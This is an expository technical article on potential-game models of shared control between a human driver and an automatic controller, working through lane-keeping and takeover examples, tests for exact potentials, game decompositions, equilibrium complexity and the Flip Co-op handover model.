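# Potential-game models of shared control between humans and autonomous systems

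## Two controllers, two objectives and one potential function

In shared control, a human and an automatic controller both influence one system, either together or in turns. In a car with lane-keeping assistance, for example, the driver turns the wheel, an electric motor adds force, and the car follows the combined result. Powered wheelchairs, remotely operated robots and road-maintenance vehicles with a manipulator arm can also use shared control. The human and the controller usually share most of their objectives, but seldom all of them. Suppose a driver wants to stay 60 cm to the left of the lane's centre to leave room for a lorry on the right, but the manufacturer tuned the lane-keeping system to hold the centre. The car can't follow both paths, even though neither is dangerous.

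Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets engineers work out where such a car will end up. In general this takes two linked calculations, one for each objective. In some games, however, engineers can use a single function, the potential, in place of both objectives. In *Limited Information Shared Control*, Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022) present their model as the first to treat human-machine cooperation this way.

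### Blending and switching

In blending, both inputs reach the system at once. The simplest rule is a weighted average,

$$u = \lambda u_H + (1-\lambda)u_A,$$

where $u_H$ is the human's input, $u_A$ is the automatic controller's and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the human drives alone, and at $\lambda = 0$ the controller does. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review many recipes for choosing the weight. Some designers fix it; others let it vary with the driver's drowsiness or with the danger of the situation. One scheme, by Jiang and Astolfi, sorts situations into a safe set, a dangerous set and a band between them. The human's input passes through untouched in the safe set, the controller takes over in the dangerous one, and a prepared mixture applies in the band. On an ordinary steering column no formula is necessary,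 because the two torques add up physically and the driver can feel the system's push. A steer-by-wire car mixes the two inputs in software.

Switching gives authority to one party at a time, so the problem is deciding when to switch. A driver who has only been supervising needs time to regain awareness of the road when taking over, and drivers react more slowly as automation takes on more of the task.

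Researchers use the terms inconsistently. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished "sharing", in which human and machine work simultaneously, from "trading", in which they take turns. Wang and colleagues swap the two terms. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found little consensus even on what counts as shared control.

### The lane as a game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a cost (or payoff) for each player at every combination of actions. A game with two players and a short list of actions can be written as two tables, one for each player's costs, and is called a bimatrix game.

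The lane example makes a small one. Measure distances in tenths of a metre, so that the driver's preferred line is at 6 and the system's is at 0. Let the driver's steering shift the car by $d$ to the left and the system's by $m$, so that the car runs at $d+m$. Each party's cost is the squared distance from its own line plus the square of its own effort:

$$J_H = (d+m-6)^2 + d^2, \qquad J_A = (d+m)^2 + m^2.$$

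Now each player has only two actions. The driver steers 3 or 4 to the left, and the system either stays idle or pushes 2 to the right. The table lists both players' costs; its last column is used below.

| Driver | System | Car's position | Driver's cost | System's cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steers 3 | idle | 3 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| steers 3 | pushes back | 1 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| steers 4 | idle | 4 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
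| steers 4 | pushes back | 2 | 32 | 8 | 0 |

When the system is idle, the driver's best choice is to steer 3. The system can then lower its cost from 9 to 5 by pushing to the right. In response, the driver steers 4, which lowers the driver's cost from 34 to 32. The adjustment stops here because neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A pair of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.

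Real steering systems can produce the same escalation. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole (2015) study a car whose front-steering controller adds its own steering angle to the driver's. The driver and the controller each have a target path, and each minimises its position and heading errors along that path plus its own steering effort. If the designer makes the controller cancel the driver's action, the driver may turn the wheel further in response. Na and Cole model the outcome as a Nash equilibrium.

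Driving also takes more than one step, and an action now changes later costs. Taking the wheel, for example, may take the driver some effort now but be worthwhile if a difficult bend lies ahead. Engineers therefore use the cost-to-go, the total cost expected from the present step to the end of the task. In a many-step game, each cell of the table holds the immediate cost of an action pair plus the cost-to-go from the situation that pair leads to. Engineers calculate these values backwards from the last step.

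Models differ greatly in how far the two cost tables agree. One extreme is pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. To find a car's worst-case behaviour, Ma and Peng (discussed by Na and Cole) modelled the driver as a disturbance that obstructs a stability controller. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), a model in which human and machine decide at each step who should have control, adapts its mathematics from games in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a system. The other extreme is the identical-interest game (also called a team game), in which both players have the same cost function. The driver and the lane-keeping system fall between these extremes, as most people and their machines presumably do.

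### What a potential function is

A potential function is one function of both players' actions that tracks what each player gains or loses by changing its own action. Write $a_i$ for the action of either player, $a_j$ for the other's, and $a_i'$ for an alternative that the first player considers. A game is an exact potential game if some function $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\Phi(a_i',a_j)-\Phi(a_i,a_j)=J_i(a_i',a_j)-J_i(a_i,a_j)$$

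for both players and all their actions. In an ordinal potential game only the direction of each change has to match:

$$\Phi(a_i',a_j)<\Phi(a_i,a_j)\iff J_i(a_i',a_j)<J_i(a_i,a_j).$$

The last column of the table is an exact potential for the lane game. When the driver moves from 3 to 4 against an idle system, the driver's cost and the potential both rise by 2. When the system starts to push against a driver who steers 4, the system's cost and the potential both fall by 8. The two remaining changes also match, even though the players have different target lines. But if the system's cost function gave twice the weight to distance from its line, no exact potential would exist. The same column would still be an ordinal potential, because every change in cost would keep its sign.

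The idea comes from economics. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal studied games in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and each resource costs more as more players use it. He showed that one sum over the resources reaches its minimum at an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definitions and the name in *Potential Games* (1996).

At the potential optimum, the action pair where $\Phi$ is lowest, no player can reduce its own cost by acting alone, since that would reduce $\Phi$ further. The optimum is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though a game can have other equilibria where the potential is higher. A finite potential game thus always has an equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite action. This is useful for shared control because some bimatrix games have equilibria only if the players choose at random, which would be an awkward way to decide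 who steers.

### Why engineers want one

An exact potential function makes a Nash equilibrium easier to calculate. Much of this research concerns linear-quadratic games, where the system's dynamics are linear and each player's cost is quadratic in states and inputs. To find an equilibrium, engineers usually solve coupled Riccati equations, one matrix equation per player, each containing the other player's unknown. As Varga and colleagues explain, an exact potential replaces the two-player game with a single-player control problem whose best input is an equilibrium of the original game. The main drawback, they note, is that exact potentials of this kind exist only for systems or costs with a special structure.

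Switching brings a similar difficulty. When human and machine have different objectives, Banik and Hovakimyan need four cost-to-go functions, because each party has one for when the human is in control and another for when the machine is. The four depend on one another, and a numerical solver may find only a local minimum. A potential function lets them read the takeover decision from two tables, one for each of these cases.

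None of this spares the designer from knowing the human's costs. Without them, nobody can check whether a potential exists.

### Other ways to handle two objectives

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to assume a common objective, as Banik and Hovakimyan do in the basic version of their model. The calculation is then as simple as with a potential. The assumption is reasonable when both parties mainly want to avoid the same crash, but poor when the driver has a reason to leave the centre line. Na and Cole come close to this assumption in their cooperative variant, where the driver and controller each minimise the sum of both path errors and their own steering effort, but not the other's effort. This variant is an exact potential game, with the sum of both errors and both efforts as the potential, so the two approaches are closer than their names suggest.

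Other engineers keep the two objectives separate and solve the game directly, which allows kinds of disagreement that no exact potential can represent. Varga (2024) takes this approach in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* and describes its central difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem: the right design for the automation depends on the human's cost function, which changes in response to the automation. His method estimates the human's control behaviour from measurements, infers a cost function from it, redesigns the automation and repeats the cycle while the system runs. One reason to expect an equilibrium is that physical interaction between people reached one in earlier research. This approach and potential-game models both assume that interaction between a person and a machine does too.

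A Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other responds, suits cases where the players' positions are unequal. In one of Na and Cole's variants, the driver leads because the driver knows how the controller will react. Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*, combine a planner that acts at every step with a driver who acts only at some. They also don't assume that the driver is perfectly rational. In their model, people choose better actions more often, but not always. This realism requires more computation because leader-follower models typically nest one optimisation inside another, as *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out in a survey of the field.

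Shared control can also work without an equilibrium. In "predict-then-blend" methods, the machine estimates the human's goal from joystick or steering input, computes its own best action towards that goal, and gives this action more weight as the estimate becomes more certain. Banik and Hovakimyan grant that this approach lets people finish tasks faster and with less effort. They object that it depends heavily on the accuracy of the prediction and on the blending rule, and often lacks stability guarantees. Their objection is fair, but an equilibrium model depends just as heavily on its cost functions.

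### What one function leaves out

Whether a potential-game model is suitable therefore depends on how much disagreement between the two objectives one function can represent. In *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, Sandholm (2009) splits any game into component games according to whose choices affect the payoffs. He proves that the whole is a potential game exactly when, within each component, all the players whose choices matter have identical payoffs. For a driver and a lane-keeping system, this means that their costs must agree in the part where their actions interact, but can differ by any amount in the parts that depend on one party's action alone.

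This second kind of disagreement can leave a player worse off. The private term, known in papers as the dummy term, is the part of a player's cost that depends only on the other player's choice. In the lane game, the driver's private term is 12 when the system is idle and 32 when it pushes back. The driver's steering cannot change this term, so it doesn't affect the driver's best action and does not appear in the potential, but it still counts toward the driver's cost. At the potential optimum, the driver's cost is 32 and the system's is 8. If the driver steered 3 and the system stayed idle, their costs would be 18 and 9. The optimum guarantees only that the driver cannot do better by steering differently against the same push. Whether it guarantees the human anything more depends on what the private terms contain.

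## Static theory: when two cost tables share an exact potential

Engineers can use a short sum to check whether two cost tables share an exact potential and to identify which disagreements between human and machine rule one out. A single takeover decision can illustrate both uses.

### A takeover decision

Suppose the human is driving. The human either stays idle and keeps control, or requests a handover. The machine either stays idle or tries to take over. In the model by Banik and Hovakimyan, control passes to the machine only if the human requests a handover and the machine tries to take over in the same step. If the machine tries to take over without a request, it spends effort and the human keeps driving.

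The human expects a cost-to-go of 10 under human control and 6 under machine control, and making a request adds 1 to the human's cost. The machine's cost-to-go is 7 under human control and 3 under its own, and taking over adds 2 to its cost. Neither party's cost includes the other's effort.

| Human | Machine | Who drives next | Human's cost | Machine's cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
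| idle | idle | human | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| idle | takes over | human | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| requests | idle | human | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| requests | takes over | machine | 7 | 5 | 0 |

It is convenient to write the last three columns as matrices, with the human's actions as rows and the machine's as columns:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\11&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}7&9\\7&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

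Here $A$ holds the human's costs, $B$ the machine's, and $\Phi$ is the potential.

### The four-cell test

Both players start idle and change their actions one at a time until both are idle again. The human makes a request, which changes the human's cost by $A_{21}-A_{11}=+1$. The machine takes over, which changes its own cost by $B_{22}-B_{21}=-2$. Then the human withdraws the request ($A_{12}-A_{22}=+3$) and the machine returns to idle ($B_{11}-B_{12}=-2$). The four changes sum to zero.

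This is no accident. If an exact potential exists, each change in a player's own cost equals the change in $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ must return to its starting value, just as altitude does on a round trip. Therefore

$$(A_{21}-A_{11})+(B_{22}-B_{21})+(A_{12}-A_{22})+(B_{11}-B_{12})=0.$$

Moving the human's entries to one side gives the test:

$$A_{11}-A_{12}-A_{21}+A_{22}=B_{11}-B_{12}-B_{21}+B_{22}.$$

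Any two-by-two game that passes the test also has an exact potential. We can construct it by choosing any value for $\Phi_{11}$ and adding the changes in order around the loop to get $\Phi_{21}$, $\Phi_{22}$ and $\Phi_{12}$. The first three changes match by construction, and the last matches because the changes around the loop sum to zero. Starting from $\Phi_{11} = 1$ gives 2, 0 and 3, as in the table. A different starting value would shift all four entries equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

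In the example, both sides equal −4. This number measures how much the value of one player's action depends on what the other does. A request raises the human's cost by 1 if the machine stays idle but lowers it by 3 if the machine takes over, a difference of 4. Taking over raises the machine's cost by 2 if the human stays idle but lowers it by 2 if the human makes a request, also a difference of 4.

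For takeover tables the test has a simple interpretation. The effort costs cancel, and each side reduces to the cost-to-go under machine control minus the cost-to-go under human control. Banik and Hovakimyan therefore require the two parties to agree on this difference (here $6-10=3-7$). They can still disagree about how costly the drive is overall, or about what each handover costs. If the machine is driving and the human can always take control back, both sides of the test are zero and an exact potential always exists, because the human alone decides who drives next. (Anyone checking the published equations should note a misprint: the last of the four conditions on the potential contains the human's takeover cost where the machine's belongs. The solution printed below it is correct.)

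For larger games, Monderer and Shapley proved that the changes must sum to zero around every closed path. With two players, checking each block of four neighbouring cells is enough. A table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $(m-1)(n-1)$ such blocks, so a game with ten actions per player requires 81 checks.

### Two equilibria and one potential optimum

The takeover game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In the first, both players are idle. A request would raise the human's cost from 10 to 11, and taking over would raise the machine's from 7 to 9. In the second, the human makes a request and the machine takes over. Withdrawing the request would raise the human's cost from 7 to 10, and going idle would raise the machine's from 5 to 7. In each of the other two cells, either player could lower its cost by changing its own action.

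The potential is 1 when both parties are idle and 0 at the handover, so the handover minimizes the potential. In this example, the handover also has a lower cost for both parties.

Players may not reach an outcome just because its potential is low. When both are idle, a change by one player alone raises the potential to 2 or 3. Players who adjust one at a time will therefore stay idle, even though a joint change would help them both.

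The argument for the potential optimum is that it requires less confidence in the other party. The human gains by making a request if the probability that the machine takes over is above 1/4:

$$11-4r<10\iff r>\tfrac14,$$

where $r$ is that probability. By the same calculation, the machine gains by taking over if the human makes a request with probability above 1/2. Staying idle requires more: the human must be over 75% sure that the machine will stay idle too. In a game with two equilibria like these, the handover has the lower potential exactly when its two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 3/4. Game theorists call such an equilibrium risk-dominant. This gives a designer a reason to program the machine for the handover, but the driver still has to expect the machine to accept.

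If the human requests with probability 1/2 and the machine takes over with probability 1/4, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a third equilibrium. Replacing both cost tables with $\Phi$ would leave all three equilibria unchanged.

### What the private terms allow

Private terms like those in the lane game exist in every exact potential game. To see why, fix the machine's action $j$. By the definition of the potential,

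$$A_{2j}-A_{1j}=\Phi_{2j}-\Phi_{1j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A_{2j}-\Phi_{2j}=A_{1j}-\Phi_{1j}.$$

The gap between the human's cost and the potential is thus the same whatever the human does. It can depend only on $j$. The same argument applies to the machine, which gives

$$A_{ij}=\Phi_{ij}+d_H(j),\qquad B_{ij}=\Phi_{ij}+d_A(i).$$

The functions $d_H$ and $d_A$ are the private terms of the human and the machine. In the example, $d_H$ is 9 when the machine stays idle and 7 when it takes over. $d_A$ is 6 when the human stays idle and 5 when the human makes a request. Conversely, any two tables of this form share the potential $\Phi$, because a player's private term cancels when that player changes action. The proof works for any number of actions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the same decomposition for a many-step game between an AI agent and a human overseer.

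The private terms can be any size. Suppose every takeover attempt startles the driver, at a cost of 5. The human's table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&15\\11&12\end{pmatrix},$$

and its four-cell sum is still −4. The potential and the equilibria are unchanged, but the handover now costs the driver 12, compared with 10 if both stay idle. If each request also costs the machine an extra 5, the potential optimum is worse for both parties than staying idle.

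When the system's cost function gave twice the weight to distance from its line, the lane game had no exact potential because the interaction between the two actions affected the two costs differently. The system's four-cell sum changed from −4 to −8, while the driver's stayed at −4.

The test can fail even when there is no real conflict, because the result depends on the units. If an engineer doubles all of the machine's costs, every decision stays the same, but its four-cell sum doubles and the test fails. In a two-by-two game, whenever the two sums have the same sign, rescaling one player's costs restores the exact potential. In the lane game, halving the system's costs is enough. The resulting function is called a weighted potential because its changes match each player's cost changes after multiplication by a fixed factor. In larger tables, a single factor has to make every block match,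 which is much harder.

### When the test fails

Now change the machine's cost at the handover from 5 to 8. This corresponds to a machine with a cost-to-go of 6, rather than 3, under its own control. A handover then improves its cost-to-go by only 1, which is less than the 2 it costs to take over. The machine's table becomes

$$B'=\begin{pmatrix}7&9\\7&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The machine's four-cell sum is −1 and the human's is still −4, so no exact potential exists. Around the loop, the cost changes are now +1, +1, +3 and −2, which sum to 3. The machine's cost is lower when it stays idle, whatever the human does. The only equilibrium is for both to stay idle, although a handover would lower the human's cost by 3.

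An ordinal potential still exists. One example is

$$\Phi'=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which rises and falls whenever the deviating player's own cost does. Its lowest entry correctly identifies the equilibrium.

But an ordinal potential is unreliable when a player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose the human thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine will take over. The human's expected cost is 10 when idle and 9.8 with a request, so making a request is better. Averaging $\Phi'$ with the same probabilities gives 0.9 for staying idle and 1.3 for a request, which is the wrong order. A weighted potential avoids this error. Multiplying the machine's costs by 4 makes its four-cell sum −4, and the corresponding potential is

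$$\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

At 30% it averages 2.4 for idle and 2.2 for a request, in agreement with the human's costs.

Some disagreements leave no potential of any kind. Consider a machine with the costs

$$B''=\begin{pmatrix}9&7\\5&7\end{pmatrix},$$

which are lower for taking over when the human is idle and lower for staying idle when the human makes a request. Starting from both idle, the machine takes over, the human makes a request, the machine goes idle and the human withdraws the request. They are back at the start, and each move has reduced the mover's own cost. A potential would have to fall at every step and still return to its initial value, which is impossible. This game has no equilibrium in definite actions.

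A cycle of this kind cannot arise in Banik and Hovakimyan's takeover tables if each player's own effort has a positive cost. While the human is driving, acting alone takes effort and changes nothing, so both players staying idle is always an equilibrium. An ordinal potential also always exists. A single takeover decision therefore has an equilibrium even without an exact potential. The exact potential is useful for comparing two equilibria and for preserving the sizes of cost changes, which matter when players are uncertain or when costs add up over several steps.

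### Locating the conflict

When the test fails, a designer may want to know how much of the disagreement between the two cost tables causes the failure. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows how to split any finite game into three parts. The nonstrategic part affects no decision, the potential part has an exact potential, and the harmonic part contains the circular incentives.

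A game can be drawn as a network in which each node is an action pair and each link joins two pairs that differ in only one player's action. Each link is labeled with the change in that player's payoff. These numbers form a flow, which the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem best known from physics, separates into a part that follows a potential and a part that circulates. The same split works for costs.

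In a two-by-two game, the nonstrategic part consists of each player's average cost over its own two actions, calculated separately for each action of the other player. The harmonic part is found by summing the cost changes around the loop and spreading the total evenly over the four moves. The potential part is whatever remains. With the machine's changed table $B'$, the loop sum is 3, so each move receives 0.75, which is the difference between harmonic entries of +0.375 and −0.375.

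| Player | Human, machine | Cost | Nonstrategic | Potential part | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | idle, idle | 10 | 10.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Human | idle, takes over | 10 | 8.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Human | requests, idle | 11 | 10.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Human | requests, takes over | 7 | 8.5 | −1.125 | −0.375 |
| Machine | idle, idle | 7 | 8 | −1.375 | 0.375 |
| Machine | idle, takes over | 9 | 8 | 1.375 | −0.375 |
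| Machine | requests, idle | 7 | 7.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Machine | requests, takes over | 8 | 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The harmonic entries show what the two parties disagree about. The human's entries are lower when both act or both stay idle, and the machine's are lower when only one of them acts. At every action pair the two entries add to zero, so one party's gain is the other's loss. In the original game, with 5 in the last cell, all the harmonic entries are zero.

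The size of the harmonic part is also informative. For the game with $B'$, the squared changes on the four links sum to 15, of which the harmonic part contributes 2.25, or 15%. For the circular game with $B''$, the share is 89%. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same split to score any finite game, and the score is zero exactly when the game is harmonic. The split also identifies the nearest exact potential game. The distance to that game limits the error from using its equilibria in place of the original game's.

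Candogan and colleagues prove that harmonic games, unlike potential games, almost never have an equilibrium in which each player picks a definite action. Choosing every action with equal probability is always an equilibrium in these games, as in rock-paper-scissors. The nonstrategic part of a game doesn't change its equilibria, but it affects how good they are. Candogan and colleagues also show that, for any game, changing this part alone can make the equilibria in definite actions coincide with the Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

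In shared control, this suggests using a gentler signal if takeover attempts startle the driver, since that reduces the driver's private term without affecting who takes control. If the harmonic part is large, the designer has to change how the machine's costs depend on the two actions together.

A simpler way to separate agreement from conflict would be to take half the sum of the two tables as the common interest and half their difference as the opposed interest. In the original takeover game, half the difference is

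$$\tfrac12(A-B)=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The game has an exact potential despite the apparent conflict, and the entries come entirely from private terms. Candogan and colleagues prefer their own split because adding a private term leaves its potential and harmonic parts unchanged. They also compare it with Sandholm's component games, which provide tests for a potential but, in their view, no insight into the components' properties.

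Exact potential games are rare, as a count of the degrees of freedom in each part of a game shows. A two-by-two game has eight costs, with four degrees of freedom in the nonstrategic part, three in the potential part and one in the harmonic part. With ten actions per player, there are 200 costs, and the three parts have 20, 99 and 81 degrees of freedom. Even a two-by-two game has an exact potential only if its costs satisfy an exact equality, and costs estimated from a driver's behaviour will almost never do so. In practice, an exact potential has to come from a modelling assumption or from how the designer chooses the machine's costs.

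### What a potential saves in computation

Every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random, but finding one can be hard. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. In its standard problem, we are given the start of one path in a network of separate directed paths and loops, and must find another end of a path. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. "Complete" means that a fast method for two-player games would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved it impossible.

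*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the proof constructs a bimatrix game in which every equilibrium simulates the circuits describing such a network. The problem remains PPAD-complete if the players accept a small error that shrinks as an inverse polynomial of the number of actions. Chen and colleagues also found that small random changes to the payoffs would not generally make the problem easy, unless all of PPAD is easy for randomised algorithms.

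Approximate equilibria are easier to compute when larger errors are allowed. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds strategies from which no player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The previous best guarantee was 1/3. This is a notable theoretical advance, but an error of almost a third of the scale is far too large for deciding who should drive.

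Polynomial-time methods probably cannot reach much smaller errors. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that they cannot reach some fixed error if PPAD problems take close to exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported faster algorithms that would refute a related assumption about logic problems, the exponential-time hypothesis. But Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the reported speedups are too small to contradict the PPAD assumption directly.

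When two cost tables share an exact potential, the cell with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. If each player has 100 actions, a computer can find that cell by searching 10,000 cells. A computer can quickly check every cell of any bimatrix game for an equilibrium in definite actions, but the hard cases are those where none exists and the players have to randomise. An exact potential guarantees that the search will succeed and provides a rule for choosing among several equilibria. The search still requires someone to write out the whole table. In potential games with many players and costs given by formulas, such as drivers choosing routes through a road network, finding an equilibrium in definite actions can be hard.

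A two-by-two takeover game can be solved by hand without a potential function, by checking its four cells and, if none is an equilibrium, solving two linear equations for the equilibrium probabilities. A potential function may save computation when decisions are repeated and the entries of each table depend on the solutions of later ones.

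## Dynamic theory: handing control back and forth between human and machine

A takeover decision affects every later one. A driver who gives up control before a bend may have to take it back halfway round, and the table for the earlier decision should include the cost of doing so. In Flip Co-op, Banik and Hovakimyan solve a chain of takeover tables. They start with a human and a machine that share a cost function, then use a potential game for a pair whose cost functions differ.

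### Ancestors in computer security

The model grew out of research on cyberattacks. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a secret key. Either player can seize the resource at any moment, at a cost, but neither knows who holds it until making a move. A player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource, minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time.

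In *FlipDyn*, Banik and Bopardikar (2022) applied the idea to a physical system that keeps moving while the players compete to control it. The game runs in discrete time steps, the players know who is in control, and simultaneous moves cancel out. The defender minimises a cost that the attacker maximises.

When control is worth more than either player's cost of moving, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender stays idle, the attacker should attack, and if the attacker attacks, the defender should defend. But if the defender defends, the attacker should stay idle, and then the defender should too. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. Suppose the defender has control, a successful attack would raise the cost-to-go by $D$, and moving costs the defender $d$ and the attacker $a$. The attacker then attacks with probability $d/D$, and the defender stays idle with probability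 $a/D$. A later version, *FlipDyn with Control* (2023), also lets the players choose how to steer the system.

Flip Co-op keeps the steps and the costs of moving but gives both players the same objective. Two simultaneous moves now complete a handover.

### One shared cost

The model has a physical state $x$, such as the car's position and heading, and an authority state, which is H when the human has control and A when the machine does. The engineer sets each party's steering rule in advance, so the game determines only who steers. At every step, each party either stays idle or acts.

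As in the earlier takeover game, control passes from the human to the machine only if both act. While the machine has control, the human is certain to get it if both act. If only the human acts, the override succeeds with probability $p$, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the human's intent probability. If only the machine acts, control stays where it is.

Each step has a running cost that depends on $x$ and on who has control. Acting adds $h$ for the human and $a$ for the machine. Let $v^{\mathrm H}$ and $v^{\mathrm A}$ be the costs-to-go from the next step if the human or the machine has control then. The two tables, with the human's actions as rows and the machine's as columns, are

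$$\Xi^{\mathrm H}=\begin{pmatrix}v^{\mathrm H}&v^{\mathrm H}+a\\v^{\mathrm H}+h&v^{\mathrm A}+h+a\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Xi^{\mathrm A}=\begin{pmatrix}v^{\mathrm A}&v^{\mathrm A}+a\\p\,v^{\mathrm H}+(1-p)\,v^{\mathrm A}+h&v^{\mathrm H}+h+a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The calculation begins at the end of the task, where the costs-to-go are the final costs. At each earlier step, the engineer adds the running cost to the lowest entry of each table to get $v^{\mathrm H}$ and $v^{\mathrm A}$ for the step before.

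Suppose a car has a straight, a bend and another straight ahead, each lasting one step. The machine's driving cost is lower than the human's on the straights but higher on the bend. Both takeover costs are 1, and $p$ is 0.9.

| Stretch | Running cost, human | Running cost, machine | Cost-to-go, human in control | Cost-to-go, machine in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first straight | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7.5 |
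| bend | 2 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| last straight | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The last straight has no future cost. In the bend, a human in control can keep it, at a future cost of 4, or hand over, at a future cost of 3 (1 for the last straight plus 2 for the two actions). Handing over costs less, and adding the bend's own cost of 2 gives a cost-to-go of 5. On the first straight, a machine in control faces a future cost of 10 if nobody acts. If the human overrides alone, the expected cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 6.5. If the machine also makes a request, success is certain but the cost is 5 + 2 = 7. The best plan is therefore for the machine to start, the human to override before the bend, and both to act to return control to the machine after it. If the probability $p$ that a lone override succeeds were 0.5, its expected cost would be 8.5, and it would be better for the machine to make the request too.

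The general rule depends on $\Delta=v^{\mathrm A}-v^{\mathrm H}$, the extra future cost of machine control. A human in control should hand over when machine control would lower the future cost by at least $h+a$, that is, when $-\Delta\ge h+a$. When the machine has control, a lone override is better than staying idle if $\Delta\ge h/p$, and better than a joint handover if $\Delta\le a/(1-p)$.

### More than one equilibrium

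Banik and Hovakimyan call the resulting strategies the unique Nash equilibrium. That is wrong for their game, because when takeover costs are positive, both parties staying idle while the human has control is always an equilibrium. In the bend, staying idle leaves a future cost of 4. The handover, with a cost of 3, is also an equilibrium, because the cost would rise to 5 if either party dropped out.

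In general, the handover becomes an equilibrium once machine control saves at least the larger of $h$ and $a$, but it leaves the team no worse off only when the saving is at least $h+a$. Between these two values there are two equilibria, and staying idle is better for the team. Above $h+a$ both equilibria remain, but the handover is better. The uniqueness claim does hold for the adversarial game, where circular incentives leave a single equilibrium. In the cooperative game with the human in control, the theorem identifies the best equilibrium for the team, but each party still needs a reason to expect the other to play it.

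### Two cost functions

For a human and a machine with different objectives, Banik and Hovakimyan set $p$ to 1 and give each party its own running costs and its own valuation of both takeover actions. Each party also has one cost-to-go function for when the human has control and another for when the machine does, which makes four in total. A superscript shows who has control, and a subscript shows whose cost it is. For example, $v_H^{\mathrm A}$ is the human's cost-to-go under machine control, and $a_H$ is the cost of the machine's action to the human.

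With the human in control, party $i$'s table is $\Xi^{\mathrm H}$ with that party's costs filled in. Its four-cell sum is

$$v_i^{\mathrm H}-(v_i^{\mathrm H}+a_i)-(v_i^{\mathrm H}+h_i)+(v_i^{\mathrm A}+h_i+a_i)=v_i^{\mathrm A}-v_i^{\mathrm H}=\Delta_i.$$

The condition for an exact potential is therefore $\Delta_H=\Delta_A$, as in the single takeover decision.

With the machine in control and $p=1$, the same sum is

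$$v_i^{\mathrm A}-(v_i^{\mathrm A}+a_i)-(v_i^{\mathrm H}+h_i)+(v_i^{\mathrm H}+h_i+a_i)=0.$$

Because the human alone decides who drives next, neither party's action affects the value of the other's action. An exact potential therefore exists whatever the parties' costs are.

One potential matrix then serves each authority state:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm H}=\begin{pmatrix}-\Delta_H-h_H-a_A&-\Delta_H-h_H\\-\Delta_H-a_A&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Phi^{\mathrm A}=\begin{pmatrix}\Delta_H-h_H-a_A&\Delta_H-h_H\\-a_A&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

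Setting $\Delta_H=-4$, $h_H=1$ and $a_A=2$ in $\Phi^{\mathrm H}$ gives the potential of the earlier takeover game. The lowest entry of $\Phi^{\mathrm H}$ is the handover when $-\Delta_H$ exceeds $h_H+a_A$, and both parties staying idle otherwise. In $\Phi^{\mathrm A}$ the machine always stays idle, and the human overrides when $\Delta_H$ exceeds $h_H$.

This result depends on the choice of $p=1$. If $p<1$, the four-cell sum under machine control is $-(1-p)\Delta_i$. The machine's request then matters, because it raises the human's chance of getting control from $p$ to 1, and the parties have to agree on $\Delta$ in this state too.

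### Why an override can fail

Banik and Hovakimyan justify $p=1$ by postulating that $p$ falls below 1 because the two parties' utilities differ, and that it would be 1 if the utilities were perfectly aligned. $p$ would then be unnecessary in a model that represents the difference directly.

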